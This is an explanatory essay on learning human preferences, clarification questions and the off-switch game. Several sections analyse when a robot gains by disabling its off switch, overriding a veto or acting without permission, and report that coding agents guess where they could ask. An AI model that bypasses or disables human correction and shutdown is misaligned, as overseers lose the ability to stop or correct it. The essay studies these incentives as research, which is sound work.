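More observation can't help, because there is nothing left to predict. An agent that treats all these explanations as possible also risks serious failure when it acts. Whatever policy it follows, at least one reward compatible with the observed behavior makes its shortfall half as large as the worst possible.

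Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this result holds even if the observer prefers simpler explanations, as Occam's razor recommends. That preference usually makes such results go away. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Any pair that fits the behavior can be run to produce it, so no pair can be much simpler than the behavior. The three silly explanations above are almost as simple as the behavior, since each takes only a line or two of code once the behavior is known.

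A sensible account of a person has to be longer because it must include how strong each bias is and why, for example, irrelevant numbers shift what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann support this claim with examples and call it a conjecture. But another part of their argument doesn't depend on it. If you reverse both the reward and the planner in the sensible account, you get a person who wants the opposite and systematically fails to get it. This reversed account predicts the same behavior and is almost exactly as simple.

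The desk robot can run into the same problem. A second robot might swap the first one's assumptions about needed papers and waste, believing that nine papers in ten are needed and that owners snatch back 80 percent of waste and 5 percent of needed papers. Both robots predict that the owner will snatch one pile in eight, so counting snatches can never show which of them is right. But when the owner ignores a pile, the first robot gives it a 2 percent chance of being needed and shreds it, while the second gives it a 98 percent chance and leaves it.

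Russell calls human behavior the ultimate source of information about human preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that it can't be the only source, because the agent's model of humans has to come from somewhere else. An uncertain agent therefore can't make up for its designer's lack of judgment just by watching people for longer. This doesn't favor the fixed-objective agent, whose designer relies on the same kind of judgment when choosing the reward.

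### How much the agent has to assume

Armstrong and Mindermann write that their result is "no reason for despair". People constantly judge what others want and where they are being irrational, and often agree. The theorem applies to human observers too, so people must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, and hope that a few of them, plus enough data, would be sufficient.

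Modest assumptions can be enough to learn a fair amount from human behavior. Psychologists routinely measure biases by assuming that participants want to win more money. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) assumes only that the learner knows how far each of several demonstrators falls short of the best. Each demonstrator then rules out some rewards, so adding demonstrators can shrink the remaining set but never enlarge it. One of the paper's guarantees holds even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, as long as together they cover enough situations. Someone still has to specify how far each demonstrator falls short, which requires judging what counts as a mistake.

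The alignment researcher Paul Christiano is less hopeful about the general case. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, he imagines a programmer who has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and who must find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano thinks this problem is wide open, even though it assumes away all the practical difficulties.

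A perfect model of a person lets an AI imitate that person but not do better. To do better, the AI has to know which parts of the behavior are mistakes, and more accurate prediction doesn't identify them, because a good model predicts the mistakes too. So the model of human error, in Christiano's words, "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair". He accepts that simple error models are good enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they will work for designing a city or running a company. By this standard, a simple error model is probably good enough for tidying a desk, but Russell's proposal is meant for machines that will do much more.

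If nobody can write a perfect model of human behavior, the practical question is whether an approximately correct one gives an approximately correct reward. Joar Skalse, in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, treats this as the test of whether learning from behavior is feasible. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive exact conditions on how far a person can depart from each standard model before the inference fails. How serious such failures are is a separate question from whether behavior carries information.

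Some biases also can't be detected from behavior alone. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated user who repeatedly chooses between options that succeed at different rates, while an assistant sees only the choices. If the user fails to notice one success in five, an option that succeeds half the time seems to them to succeed 40 percent of the time. They then act exactly like an unbiased user whose option succeeds 40 percent of the time. The paper proves that no method based only on the choices can tell these two users apart better than a coin flip, no matter how many choices it has to work with.

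An assistant that intervenes can sometimes do better. A user with confirmation bias tends to dismiss failures of an option they already believe in. If the assistant deliberately makes that option fail several times in a row, an unbiased user gives up on it, but the biased user keeps choosing it. With enough failures, the assistant can identify the bias as reliably as needed. The test doesn't help with the user who misses one success in five, because that user and an unbiased one both recognize a forced failure as a failure. Even when the test works, the user has to sit through the failures the assistant caused.

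## Asking for clarification

An agent that can talk can ask questions instead of inferring everything from behavior. Under Good's theorem, evidence never lowers an agent's expected reward if obtaining it takes no time or other resources. But somebody has to stop and answer each question, so the agent needs a way to tell which questions are worth the interruption.

### When a question is worth its cost

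In the invented desk example, a question costs 0.1 and the owner always answers truthfully. The robot then shreds the papers if they are waste, for a reward of 1, and leaves them if the owner needs them, for a reward of 0. If $p$ is the probability that the owner needs them, asking is worth

$$(1-p)(1) + p(0) - 0.1 = 0.9 - p.$$

Shredding without asking is worth $1 - 6p$, and leaving the papers is worth 0. Asking therefore beats shredding when $p$ is above 0.02 and beats leaving when $p$ is below 0.9.

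| $p$ | Shred | Leave | Ask | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.89 | Shred |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 | Ask |
| 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 0.73 | Ask |
| 0.5 | −2 | 0 | 0.4 | Ask |
| 0.95 | −4.7 | 0 | −0.05 | Leave |

Asking helps most at $p = 1/6$, where shredding the papers and leaving them have the same expected reward. It helps less at $p = 0.5$, even though the robot is most uncertain about the papers there. Without an answer, the robot would leave them, so the answer only helps in the half of cases where they are waste.

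Whether the robot should ask before shredding papers depends on how bad a mistake would be as well as how likely it is. Suppose the papers are needed with probability $p$, shredding needed papers causes a loss of $L$, and asking causes a loss of $c$. Asking is then better than shredding whenever $pL > c$. If $c = 0.1$, the robot should ask when $p$ is above 0.002 if the loss is 50, but only when $p$ is above 0.2 if the loss is 0.5.

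The fixed-objective robot never asks, because no answer can change its objective. It scores shredding at 1 and asking before shredding at 0.9. At $p = 0.1$ it earns an average of 0.4, half of what the uncertain robot earns. Giving it the correct average reward for shredding wouldn't help, because that average is 0.4 and it would still shred. A robot that judged every option by its worst case wouldn't ask either, since asking might lower its reward by 0.1 and gain nothing.

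Sometimes the best plan is to watch how the owner reacts before deciding whether to ask. Suppose each interruption lowers the payoff by 0.2 and, as before, the owner snatches back needed papers 80 percent of the time and waste 5 percent of the time. Asking about every pile gives an expected payoff of 0.7 per pile. If the robot instead reaches for the papers and asks only when the owner snatches them back, it asks about one pile in eight and the expected payoff rises to 0.775.

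### Learning and acting in one process

The desk robot can weigh a question against its other actions when it needs an answer. Many systems that learn from people can't, because they finish learning before they start to act. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), by Shah, Freire and colleagues, compares the two designs. A *reward learner* has one part that interacts with a person and estimates the reward, and another that acts on that estimate. An *assistant* does both in one process, so it can include questions in its plans.

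On the podcast TalkRL, Shah illustrated the difference with a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. The robot doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. An assistant can make the crust, wait for Alice to come home, ask which filling she wants, and finish the pie. A reward learner can't make this plan, because the part that bakes has no way to ask. It has to guess the filling or put off baking until it has finished asking.

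An assistant also has a reason to skip questions whose answers it won't use. Shah describes a household robot that asks its owner what time they like to eat dinner, what color they would paint the house, and where they would want to hide if aliens came from Mars. All three answers would tell the robot something about the owner's reward function, so a system that is only trying to learn that function might ask any of them. The robot has to predict which situations it will face to recognize that it can put off the question about aliens. In a reward learning system, the part that chooses actions makes such predictions, and the part that learns the reward function does not.

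In the desk example, suppose the robot might encounter ten kinds of paper, each with a 10 percent chance of being needed, but only one kind is on the desk today. Asking about that kind gives an expected reward of 0.8. Asking about all ten in advance deducts a total of 1 from the reward and leaves an expected reward of −0.1, if the answers are no use on other days.

Shah's other example is a robot that sees someone collecting ingredients and fetches the mixing bowl. An assistant can do this the first time it sees the person bake, while a reward learner would have to watch the whole cake being made before it could help with the next one.

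A reward learner and an assistant are equivalent when all communication has to come before any action. Once the robot starts acting, it can't learn anything more about the reward, so it only needs the average of its candidate reward functions. A reward learner can be just as uncertain as an assistant and still be unable to ask questions that come up while it is acting.

These comparisons concern ideal agents that solve their mathematical problem perfectly. Shah told TalkRL that the paper does not address how to build such agents, and that training on human feedback could produce either design.

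### An assistant that cannot ask

AssistanceZero, the Minecraft assistant, learns and acts in one process, but it cannot ask questions in the game. It and the person move around a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 positions, placing and breaking blocks, and only the person can see the blueprint. Both receive a reward of 1 for a correct change to the building and −1 for a wrong one. The blueprints come from houses that people designed in an earlier study, and Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistant on houses they had not used in training.

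The researchers first tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, which gave almost no help. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to place hardly any. After they adjusted its rewards and added a training signal for correct blocks, it built 7 percent of the house.

AssistanceZero separates predicting the person's goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. As in AlphaZero, the network proposes actions and estimates how well the game will go from each position. AssistanceZero's network also predicts which block belongs at each location in the finished house and what the person will do next. The search uses these predictions to simulate the consequences of an action, and scores them by their average reward over the possible houses.

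With this method, the assistant built 27 percent of the house, which saved the simulated person about 40 building actions. It did just as well when the researchers turned off the search after training.

The assistant also needed a model of human behavior. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions and compared eight models of how they played. The models that assumed people choose nearly the best action, including one close to the Boltzmann model, predicted real players badly and produced the worst assistants. The best assistants came from models that combined imitation of the recorded players with planning.

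The researchers then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained more like today's commercial systems. One learned to predict what a builder would do next, much like a code-completion tool. The other started from the same model, then learned to imitate an expert human assistant. The simulated person in this test was a better builder than the one in the PPO comparison.

| Assistant | House finished | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
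|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

In a human study, sixteen participants each built the same house five times, once for practice and then once in each of four conditions: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an expert human. The researchers varied the order of the conditions to balance out the effect of practice, and didn't tell participants which assistant they had. Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They were also impressed by how it learned from corrections. When it had placed several wrong blocks and the player broke one or two, it removed others itself.

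None of the baselines shows whether AssistanceZero did better because it was uncertain about the reward. PPO faced the same uncertainty about the house and did worse because it was a weaker algorithm for the problem. The other two assistants didn't know the blueprint either, and they differed from AssistanceZero in their training data, training objective and ability to plan.

The most informative test removed the network's memory, so it could no longer build up evidence from the person's earlier actions. The assistant's contribution fell from 25 percent of the house to slightly below zero, meaning it did more harm than good. This suggests learning about the goal during the task is essential, although losing its memory could also have hurt the assistant in other ways. A cleaner test would keep the same network but have it pick the most likely house at the start and build as though it were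 certain.

### When a move has to serve as an answer

If a person and an assistant can't talk, the person's actions must both get the task done and show the assistant what the person wants. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows how this can go wrong in an example that starts with a stack of two blocks. The person wants either a wide shape, which needs two more blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. The person adds one block, and then the robot adds the last one.

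Suppose the person puts a block at the side. A standard robot interprets this as if the person were working alone. Somebody who wants the wide shape would always choose the side, while somebody who wants the tall one would choose it half the time. If the robot's prior for the wide shape is $b$, its posterior is

$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

With a prior of 0.2 that the person wants the wide shape, the posterior is only 1/3, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person had started on top instead, the robot would have been certain that they wanted the tall shape. Whenever the prior is below 1/3, the person has no move that gets them the wide shape, however rational the robot assumes they are.

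Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have the robot assume that the person chose the move with the robot's response in mind. Somebody who wanted the tall shape could have put a block on top, so the robot infers from a block at the side that the person wants the wide shape. Its posterior for the wide shape approaches 1 as the assumed rationality of the person increases. They prove that this one round of reasoning gives the best possible pair of policies for the whole game if every goal has its own signal and signaling carries no penalty for the person. The robot can also compute it quickly. Some ambiguity remains when one move fits several goals. They worked out the result for idealized players and did not test it on people, who may not realize that the robot is looking for a signal. If the robot could talk, it could settle the matter by asking which shape the person wants.

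A person and an assistant can also develop a code over many rounds. In the version Ananthakrishnan and colleagues studied, the person sees their own current preference and acts, and the assistant sees only the action and responds. They found efficient algorithms for both players that earn at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 percent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned in hindsight, minus a shortfall. Over $T$ rounds, the shortfall grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$, so its average per round shrinks toward zero. If the two agree beforehand on how sequences of human actions map to assistant policies, the shortfall grows only as $\sqrt{T}$, close to the best possible rate. They proved that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63 percent.

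This guarantee requires the person to follow an algorithm too. It also assumes the assistant sees the reward after every round, which a real assistant usually can't. With that feedback, the assistant can learn by trial and error which responses work, without assigning probabilities to what the person might want.

Real users often don't follow the plan. Dieckow and Murena (*Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users*, 2026) studied an AI that can only suggest actions, which the user is free to reject. They found that suggesting the best action for the task can leave users worse off than no help. This could happen if a step only helps when the user also accepts the next one. Their method estimates how likely the user is to accept a suggestion and what the user will do after rejecting it.

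### Do language models ask?

Language models can ask in plain words, but they often guess instead. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode on 2,208 versions of instructions for running software systems, and found that missing details mainly made the agents guess rather than fail. *ClarEval* (2026) evaluated eleven coding agents and found that most lacked systematic clarification skills.

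Newer models don't necessarily ask more. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) gave OpenAI models instructions to place a piece, which could be unclear about which piece the speaker meant. GPT-5 asked for clarification in 24 percent of text turns, compared with 9 percent for GPT-5.5 and 2 percent for the older GPT-4.1. All three asked more often when their own probabilities were spread over more pieces, and almost all their questions named the piece causing the confusion.

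*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly comparing a fixed-objective agent with a reward-uncertain one. It tested the same models under two prompts. One prompt told the model to treat the user's instruction as the complete specification. The other told it to treat the instruction as evidence, inspect the project, run experiments and ask when needed. In the paper's running example, an online checkout keeps timing out and the user asks for a module that retries the payment. The logs show that most timed-out payments went through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice.

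Each of the 64 software and research tasks had five requirements, and the instruction covered two at most. Across eight frontier models, the evidence prompt raised the share of requirements met on the first submission by 16 to 34 percentage points. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, the share rose from 32 to 49 percent. It met 89 percent when it had the full specification, so even with the evidence prompt it missed a lot that it could have worked out from the project. By the fourth submission, after a simulated user had reported problems with the earlier ones, the prompt's advantage had shrunk to between 7 and 24 points.

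The result supports Russell's side, but the prompts differed in more than how they treated the instruction. Only one invited the model to investigate and ask questions, so some of the gain may have come from more thorough investigation. The experiment also shows that asking isn't always enough, because the simulated users didn't know about the missing requirements and the models had to find them in the code and records.

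*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a system in which language models carry out something like the desk calculation. REVOIR treats a conversation as an assistance game. It lists several things the user might mean and weights each based on the conversation so far. For each question it might ask, it simulates the user's answer, estimates how good its response would then be, and subtracts a penalty for the exchange. It asks a question only if the result is higher than the estimated value of responding immediately.

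In simulated household tasks, such as making breakfast for a user with unstated preferences about milk, REVOIR satisfied about 50 percent of the preferences. An assistant that always asked did about as well, but REVOIR asked only about one-eleventh as many questions. A model fine-tuned to ask for clarification satisfied 44 percent. When REVOIR also had examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56 to 59 percent, but the increase may have come from the examples rather than from better questions.

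More reasoning alone didn't produce the same behavior. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary models asked fewer questions when their reasoning effort was raised. They suggest that the models used the extra reasoning to write better answers instead of considering whether to ask.

### Would a reward for good questions do as well?

A designer might get the same behavior from a fixed-objective agent by rewarding it for asking, but a crude reward doesn't work in the desk example. If the fixed-objective robot gets a bonus of 0.2 per question, it will ask the owner about the papers and then shred them whatever the answer, because the answer doesn't change its objective. If nothing limits the number of bonuses, it will keep asking.

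Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, designed a better reward for clarifying questions. With prompting alone, their models asked about every query or asked vague questions. Their training method, CIGAsk, rewards a question according to how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer. To teach the model when to ask, the method also adds a final bonus or penalty that depends on whether the query was ambiguous. On three benchmarks, the trained model beat the strongest outside competitor, which was built on a larger model. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) similarly scores a question by how far the reply moves the model toward the user's true goal.

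A model trained with a fixed formula can therefore learn to ask good questions. But CIGAsk's formula uses the correct answer, which the model can't see when it decides whether to ask, so the model has to learn to do well without knowing what the user wants. A reward-uncertain agent does the same, though here nobody has written down a prior for the model. AssistanceZero's training likewise scored it against a blueprint it couldn't see. This kind of training is better understood as a way to build a reward-uncertain agent than as an alternative to one.

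A fixed rule for when to ask is a more genuine alternative. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) prompts the model to rate from 0 to 1 how much the request leaves open, and to ask if the rating reaches a set threshold. In the desk example, asking whenever $p$ is between 0.02 and 0.9, and acting on the answer, would match the uncertain robot exactly. But the lower limit is the cost of the question divided by the loss, so the designer would need a different rule for tax records than for old newspapers. The uncertain robot works out the limit from its candidate rewards, if those rewards give the losses correctly.

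REVOIR's results give some support to valuing questions by their effect on the outcome. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared it with a version that valued questions by how much they reduced uncertainty, and with a method that kept asking until its uncertainty was low enough. With GPT-5.4-mini, both alternatives came close to REVOIR's accuracy but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Both also assigned probabilities to what the user might mean, so uncertainty about the goal wasn't enough to make them ask efficiently. The comparison didn't include CIGAsk, and a well-trained model might still do as well as REVOIR without the explicit calculation.

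### Asking too often

Whether a question is worth asking depends partly on how easily the person can correct a mistake. When users in one test could correct a wrong answer after seeing it, REVOIR asked fewer questions, and the total of its questions and the users' corrections also fell. Every other method in that comparison needed more clarification in total. The desk robot that reaches for the papers and waits for a reaction uses the same strategy, which works only if the owner can step in before the shredder starts.

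Some researchers account for the burden of questions in their methods. *ClarEval* penalizes redundant questions, and the prompt in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* allows only one concise question at a time and forbids repeating questions or asking for anything the agent could look up. But it is hard to know how heavily to penalize a question. REVOIR's household tests subtracted 0.0005 per question, on a scale where satisfying every preference earned 1, and the users were simulated. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call testing with real users an important next step.

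Real people may get tired of questions and stop reading them carefully. If the desk owner gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, asking at $p = 0.1$ is worth $0.8 - 1.4e$. If the owner is wrong one time in ten, asking is worth 0.66, which is still well above the value of not asking. Once more than about 29 percent of the answers are wrong, the robot does better to shred the papers without asking. A robot that asks about every scrap of paper could make its owner that careless, and its questions would then be useless for the papers that matter.

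## Accepting correction and shutdown

A robot that accepts shutdown lets a person decide, even when its own estimate favors going ahead. This is called *deference*, and it differs from asking a question, because a robot that asks still makes the decision itself once it has the answer. Russell's argument for expecting deference from reward-uncertain agents is based on the off-switch game.

### The off-switch game

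Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set up the game between a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is $U$. The human acts on $U$ but can't write it down, so the robot has only probabilities over what it might be. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act without giving the human a say, for example by disabling its off switch. The result is worth $U$.
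- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either allows it, for a result of $U$, or switches the robot off, for a result of 0.

Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the human allows an action worth $U$. Waiting is then worth $\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U]$. Without the human, the robot would choose the better of acting and switching itself off, so its incentive to defer is

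$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0).$$

The robot's incentive to wait depends on how closely the human's choice follows $U$. If the off switch went off at random, $\pi$ would be a constant $q$ and waiting would be worth $q\,\mathbb{E}[U]$, which is never more than the robot could get by deciding for itself.

A perfectly rational human allows the action exactly when $U$ is at least 0. Theorem 1 in the paper shows that the incentive is then

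$$\Delta = \min\big\{\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\big\} \ge 0.$$

Deferring to the human avoids the harm the robot would cause by taking a bad action, and keeps the benefit it would lose by switching itself off when the action is good. Deferring is therefore strictly better than both alternatives whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, even if it is 99 percent sure that the action is good. This is closely related to Good's theorem, because the human's decision gives the robot evidence about whether $U$ is positive without lowering its payoff.

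A robot that is certain of $U$ has no such incentive. If it is sure the action has positive value $U$, $\Delta$ is $-U(1-\pi(U))$, which is zero if the human never stops a good action and negative otherwise. The paper's corollary is that waiting is optimal for such a robot only if the human is perfectly rational, and even then the robot gains nothing by waiting. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats human override as a loss for any agent that regards its goal as settled, whatever that goal is.

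A fixed-objective agent can still have a reason to wait when the human knows something about the world that it doesn't. The desk robot might let its owner stop it because the owner can see a paper clip that would jam the shredder. But if the owner stops it because the papers matter, the robot can only treat that as a mistake.

### Humans who make mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then allowed for human error. They assumed that the robot's beliefs about $U$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Theorem 2 splits the incentive into a gain and a loss:

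$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C).$$

$C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess, either by stopping an action the robot favored or by allowing one it would have dropped. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random. In the first term, the robot's uncertainty multiplies $\pi'$, the slope of $\pi$, which measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action as its value rises. The result follows from a standard identity for normal distributions, $\mathbb{E}[U\pi(U)] = \mu\,\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)] + \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]$.

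For example, suppose the robot expects an action to be worth 1. One human judges its value perfectly. Another misjudges it by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, and allows the action if it seems to be worth more than 0. The incentive to defer is then:

| Robot's uncertainty ($\sigma$) | Perfect human | Fallible human |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.16 |
| 1 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
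| 2 | 0.40 | 0.32 |

The fixed-objective robot in the top row loses by deferring to the fallible human. The slightly uncertain robot also loses, but by much less. Only the most uncertain robot has a reason to keep its off switch working for both people.

Some people shouldn't be able to switch off an AI they are using. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what to do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. A car with a fixed objective would also have a reason to ignore the toddler, but it would have the same reason to ignore a competent adult who occasionally made mistakes.

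Uncertainty strengthens the robot's incentive to defer, but too much of it makes the robot less useful. The paper tests this with a robot that gets a noisy observation of what an unknown customer wants. The robot was most useful when it was as uncertain as the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty gave it a stronger incentive to wait but reduced its value to the customer, because it became worse at working out what to propose. The loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from. The paper also concludes that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct.

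### The desk with a veto

In the invented desk example, suppose the robot can announce that it is about to shred a pile of papers, and the owner can veto this without losing anything. The owner needs one pile in ten, and shredding without asking is worth 0.4 on average. If the owner never makes a mistake, they veto only the shredding of piles they need, so asking first is worth 0.9 on average. Deferring therefore gains 0.5, the average loss avoided by not shredding needed papers.

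The fixed-objective robot scores shredding any pile at 1, so it counts each veto as a loss of 1. If the owner vetoes one pile in ten, the robot expects to lose 0.1 per pile by waiting for approval, which gives it a reason to disable the veto. Disabling it would leave the owner worse off by an average of 0.5 per pile. Giving the robot the correct average reward of 0.4 doesn't fix this, because it would still expect to lose 0.04 per pile by waiting.

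Suppose the owner makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, whether the papers are needed or not. Deferring is then worth $0.9 - 1.4e$, the same as asking this owner, but without subtracting 0.1 for the interruption. This exceeds 0.4 if $e$ is below about 36 percent. At that error rate, a veto raises the robot's probability that the papers are needed from 10 percent to $1/6$, the point at which shredding them and leaving them are equally good. More generally, when a robot expects an action to be good, its incentive to defer equals $-\Pr(\text{veto})\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{veto}]$, which is positive only if a veto would convince it that the action is bad. A reward-uncertain robot therefore stops only if the stop command persuades it, which is weaker than obedience.

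Real owners rarely make both kinds of mistake equally often. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) drops the assumption of normally distributed beliefs and allows any pattern of human error. It shows that the robot's best choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value when good and when bad, and how often the human decides correctly in each case.

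In the desk example, let $a$ be the share of waste that the owner vetoes shredding by mistake and $b$ the share of needed papers that the owner lets the robot shred. Deferring is worth $0.9(1-a) - 0.5b$, so it is the better choice when $0.9a + 0.5b$ is below 0.5. If the owner never vetoes shredding waste, deferring is better even if they catch only a few of the needed papers. If they catch every needed paper, deferring is better as long as they veto shredding less than about 56 percent of the waste.

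Wängberg and colleagues model a person who makes mistakes as a rational player whose preferences are sometimes reversed. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that people don't try to minimize their own utility. This is a fair criticism of the psychology, but it doesn't affect the five numbers, because when there are only two options, someone who makes a mistake picks the worse one, whatever the reason.

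### Neth's objections

Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that even small errors can make a confident robot stop deferring. Neth adapts an example from *Human Compatible* in which an assistant might book an expensive hotel for Alice. Suppose the assistant thinks the booking's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. Letting Alice decide is worth 18, because there is a 60 percent chance that she will approve a booking worth 30 on average.

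If the range is −10 to 90 instead, booking is worth 40 and deferring to Alice is worth 40.5. If her answer is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, deferring is worth $40.5 - 41\varepsilon$, which is less than booking once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 1.2 percent. With the original range, deferring would still be better than booking at an error rate of 30 percent.

The error could come from a bad phone line, but Neth considers deeper causes more important. Alice might lie, or deceive herself about what she wants. A designer could build an assistant that ignores these possibilities, but it would model people poorly and be bad at many other tasks.

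The assistant in this example satisfies every assumption of Good's theorem and still doesn't defer. The theorem gives it a reason to hear Alice's answer, but not to be bound by it. Neth explains that deferring, unlike just learning her answer, takes away the assistant's option to book the hotel after she says no.

One reply is that the assistant is right not to defer when Alice's answer is probably a mistake. Neth accepts this if the assistant has a reasonable prior, but the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from having to get such details right. In the desk example, the error rate the robot tolerates depends heavily on its prior. If it thinks the owner needs one pile in ten, it accepts vetoes up to an error rate of 36 percent, but if it thinks the owner needs one in a hundred, it stops accepting them at about 5 percent.

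Neth also objects that an AI might not value learning. Some decision rules give extra weight to bad outcomes, and an agent that follows one can prefer to avoid evidence because it might be misleading. Designers might choose such a rule to make an agent more careful.

Good's theorem also assumes that the agent is certain it will update its probabilities correctly. Exact updating is computationally intractable for large problems, and an advanced agent would know that its own updating could go wrong. Neth points out that if the agent assigns any nonzero probability to updating incorrectly, then in some situations its best choice is to refuse free evidence.

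It is unclear how often such situations arise. Neth argues that a single failure to defer could be catastrophic, and that misleading statements about preferences are too common to assume that failures would be rare. The off-switch results therefore don't guarantee deference. But a fixed-objective assistant that was certain the booking was worth 40 would have a reason to bypass Alice if she ever rejected a good booking. The uncertain assistant is easier to stop, although the range of error it tolerates can be very narrow.

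### When the robot knows more than the human

The original game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, including Russell, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that a robot can have a reason to bypass even a perfectly rational human.

In their example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code it has was written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

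| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person does best to stop it on version 1.0, where running the code loses 1 on average, and to allow it on version 2.0, where it gains 2. The expected payoff is 1. The best plan is for the assistant to run old code immediately and wait only when it has new code, which raises the expected payoff to 1.75. This is better because running old code by mistake loses little, while waiting would forfeit the +3.

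Garber and colleagues proved that, in optimal play, the robot can always defer if the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows, and never needs to defer if the robot knows everything relevant that the human knows. When each knows something relevant that the other doesn't, giving the human more information, or the robot less, can make the robot defer less often. Letting the two exchange a limited message can have the same effect.

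The uncertainty in the file example is about facts. A fixed-objective assistant with the correct payoff table would act the same way, waiting when the code is new and bypassing the person when it is old. So the robot defers because the human has useful information that it lacks. What the human wants is only one kind of useful information, but it is the kind that a fixed-objective agent can't learn.

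In the example, the assistant does better for the person on average by running old code without permission, but it also becomes harder to correct, so these two standards for judging an agent can conflict. The better average result doesn't justify making the assistant harder to correct if the payoff table is wrong, and people worry most about shutdown when an AI knows much more than they do.

### Learning preferences before the decision

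In the original game, the robot starts with probabilities over $U$. Benavoli and colleagues added a step in which it learns them from preferences the human states, such as liking one risotto recipe more than another. The robot uses these preferences to estimate the human's utility function, then proposes a new recipe and decides whether to defer.

The earlier results still hold in this version. An uncertain robot always defers to a rational human, and a certain robot never defers to a human who makes mistakes. If answering the robot lowers the payoff at all, a certain robot doesn't defer even to a rational human, because it expects to gain nothing from the answer. In the desk example, the uncertain robot would still defer to a rational owner if each answer lowered the payoff by less than 0.5.

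Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which a person with a randomly drawn utility function gave 30 noisy preferences. They compared four robots that learned from the same preferences. One kept only the most likely utility function, as an ordinary neural network would, and never deferred. The other three kept a range of possible functions and made broadly similar decisions.

This is close to a direct comparison, since the first robot effectively had a fixed objective that it had learned. But the theorem had already ruled out deference by that robot, and the experiment recorded only the robots' decisions, so we don't know from it how much better off the simulated people were.

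The way researchers collect preferences can also make people look less rational than they are. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers a person with two aims that sometimes conflict. A robot's owner, for example, might want both privacy and complete records. If the robot repeatedly asks the owner to choose between shredding and keeping old bank statements, the owner may weigh the two aims differently each time and give different answers. A robot that assumes the owner has one fixed set of priorities will treat these differences as errors, and if it is certain of its estimate of those priorities, it will have a reason to bypass the owner.

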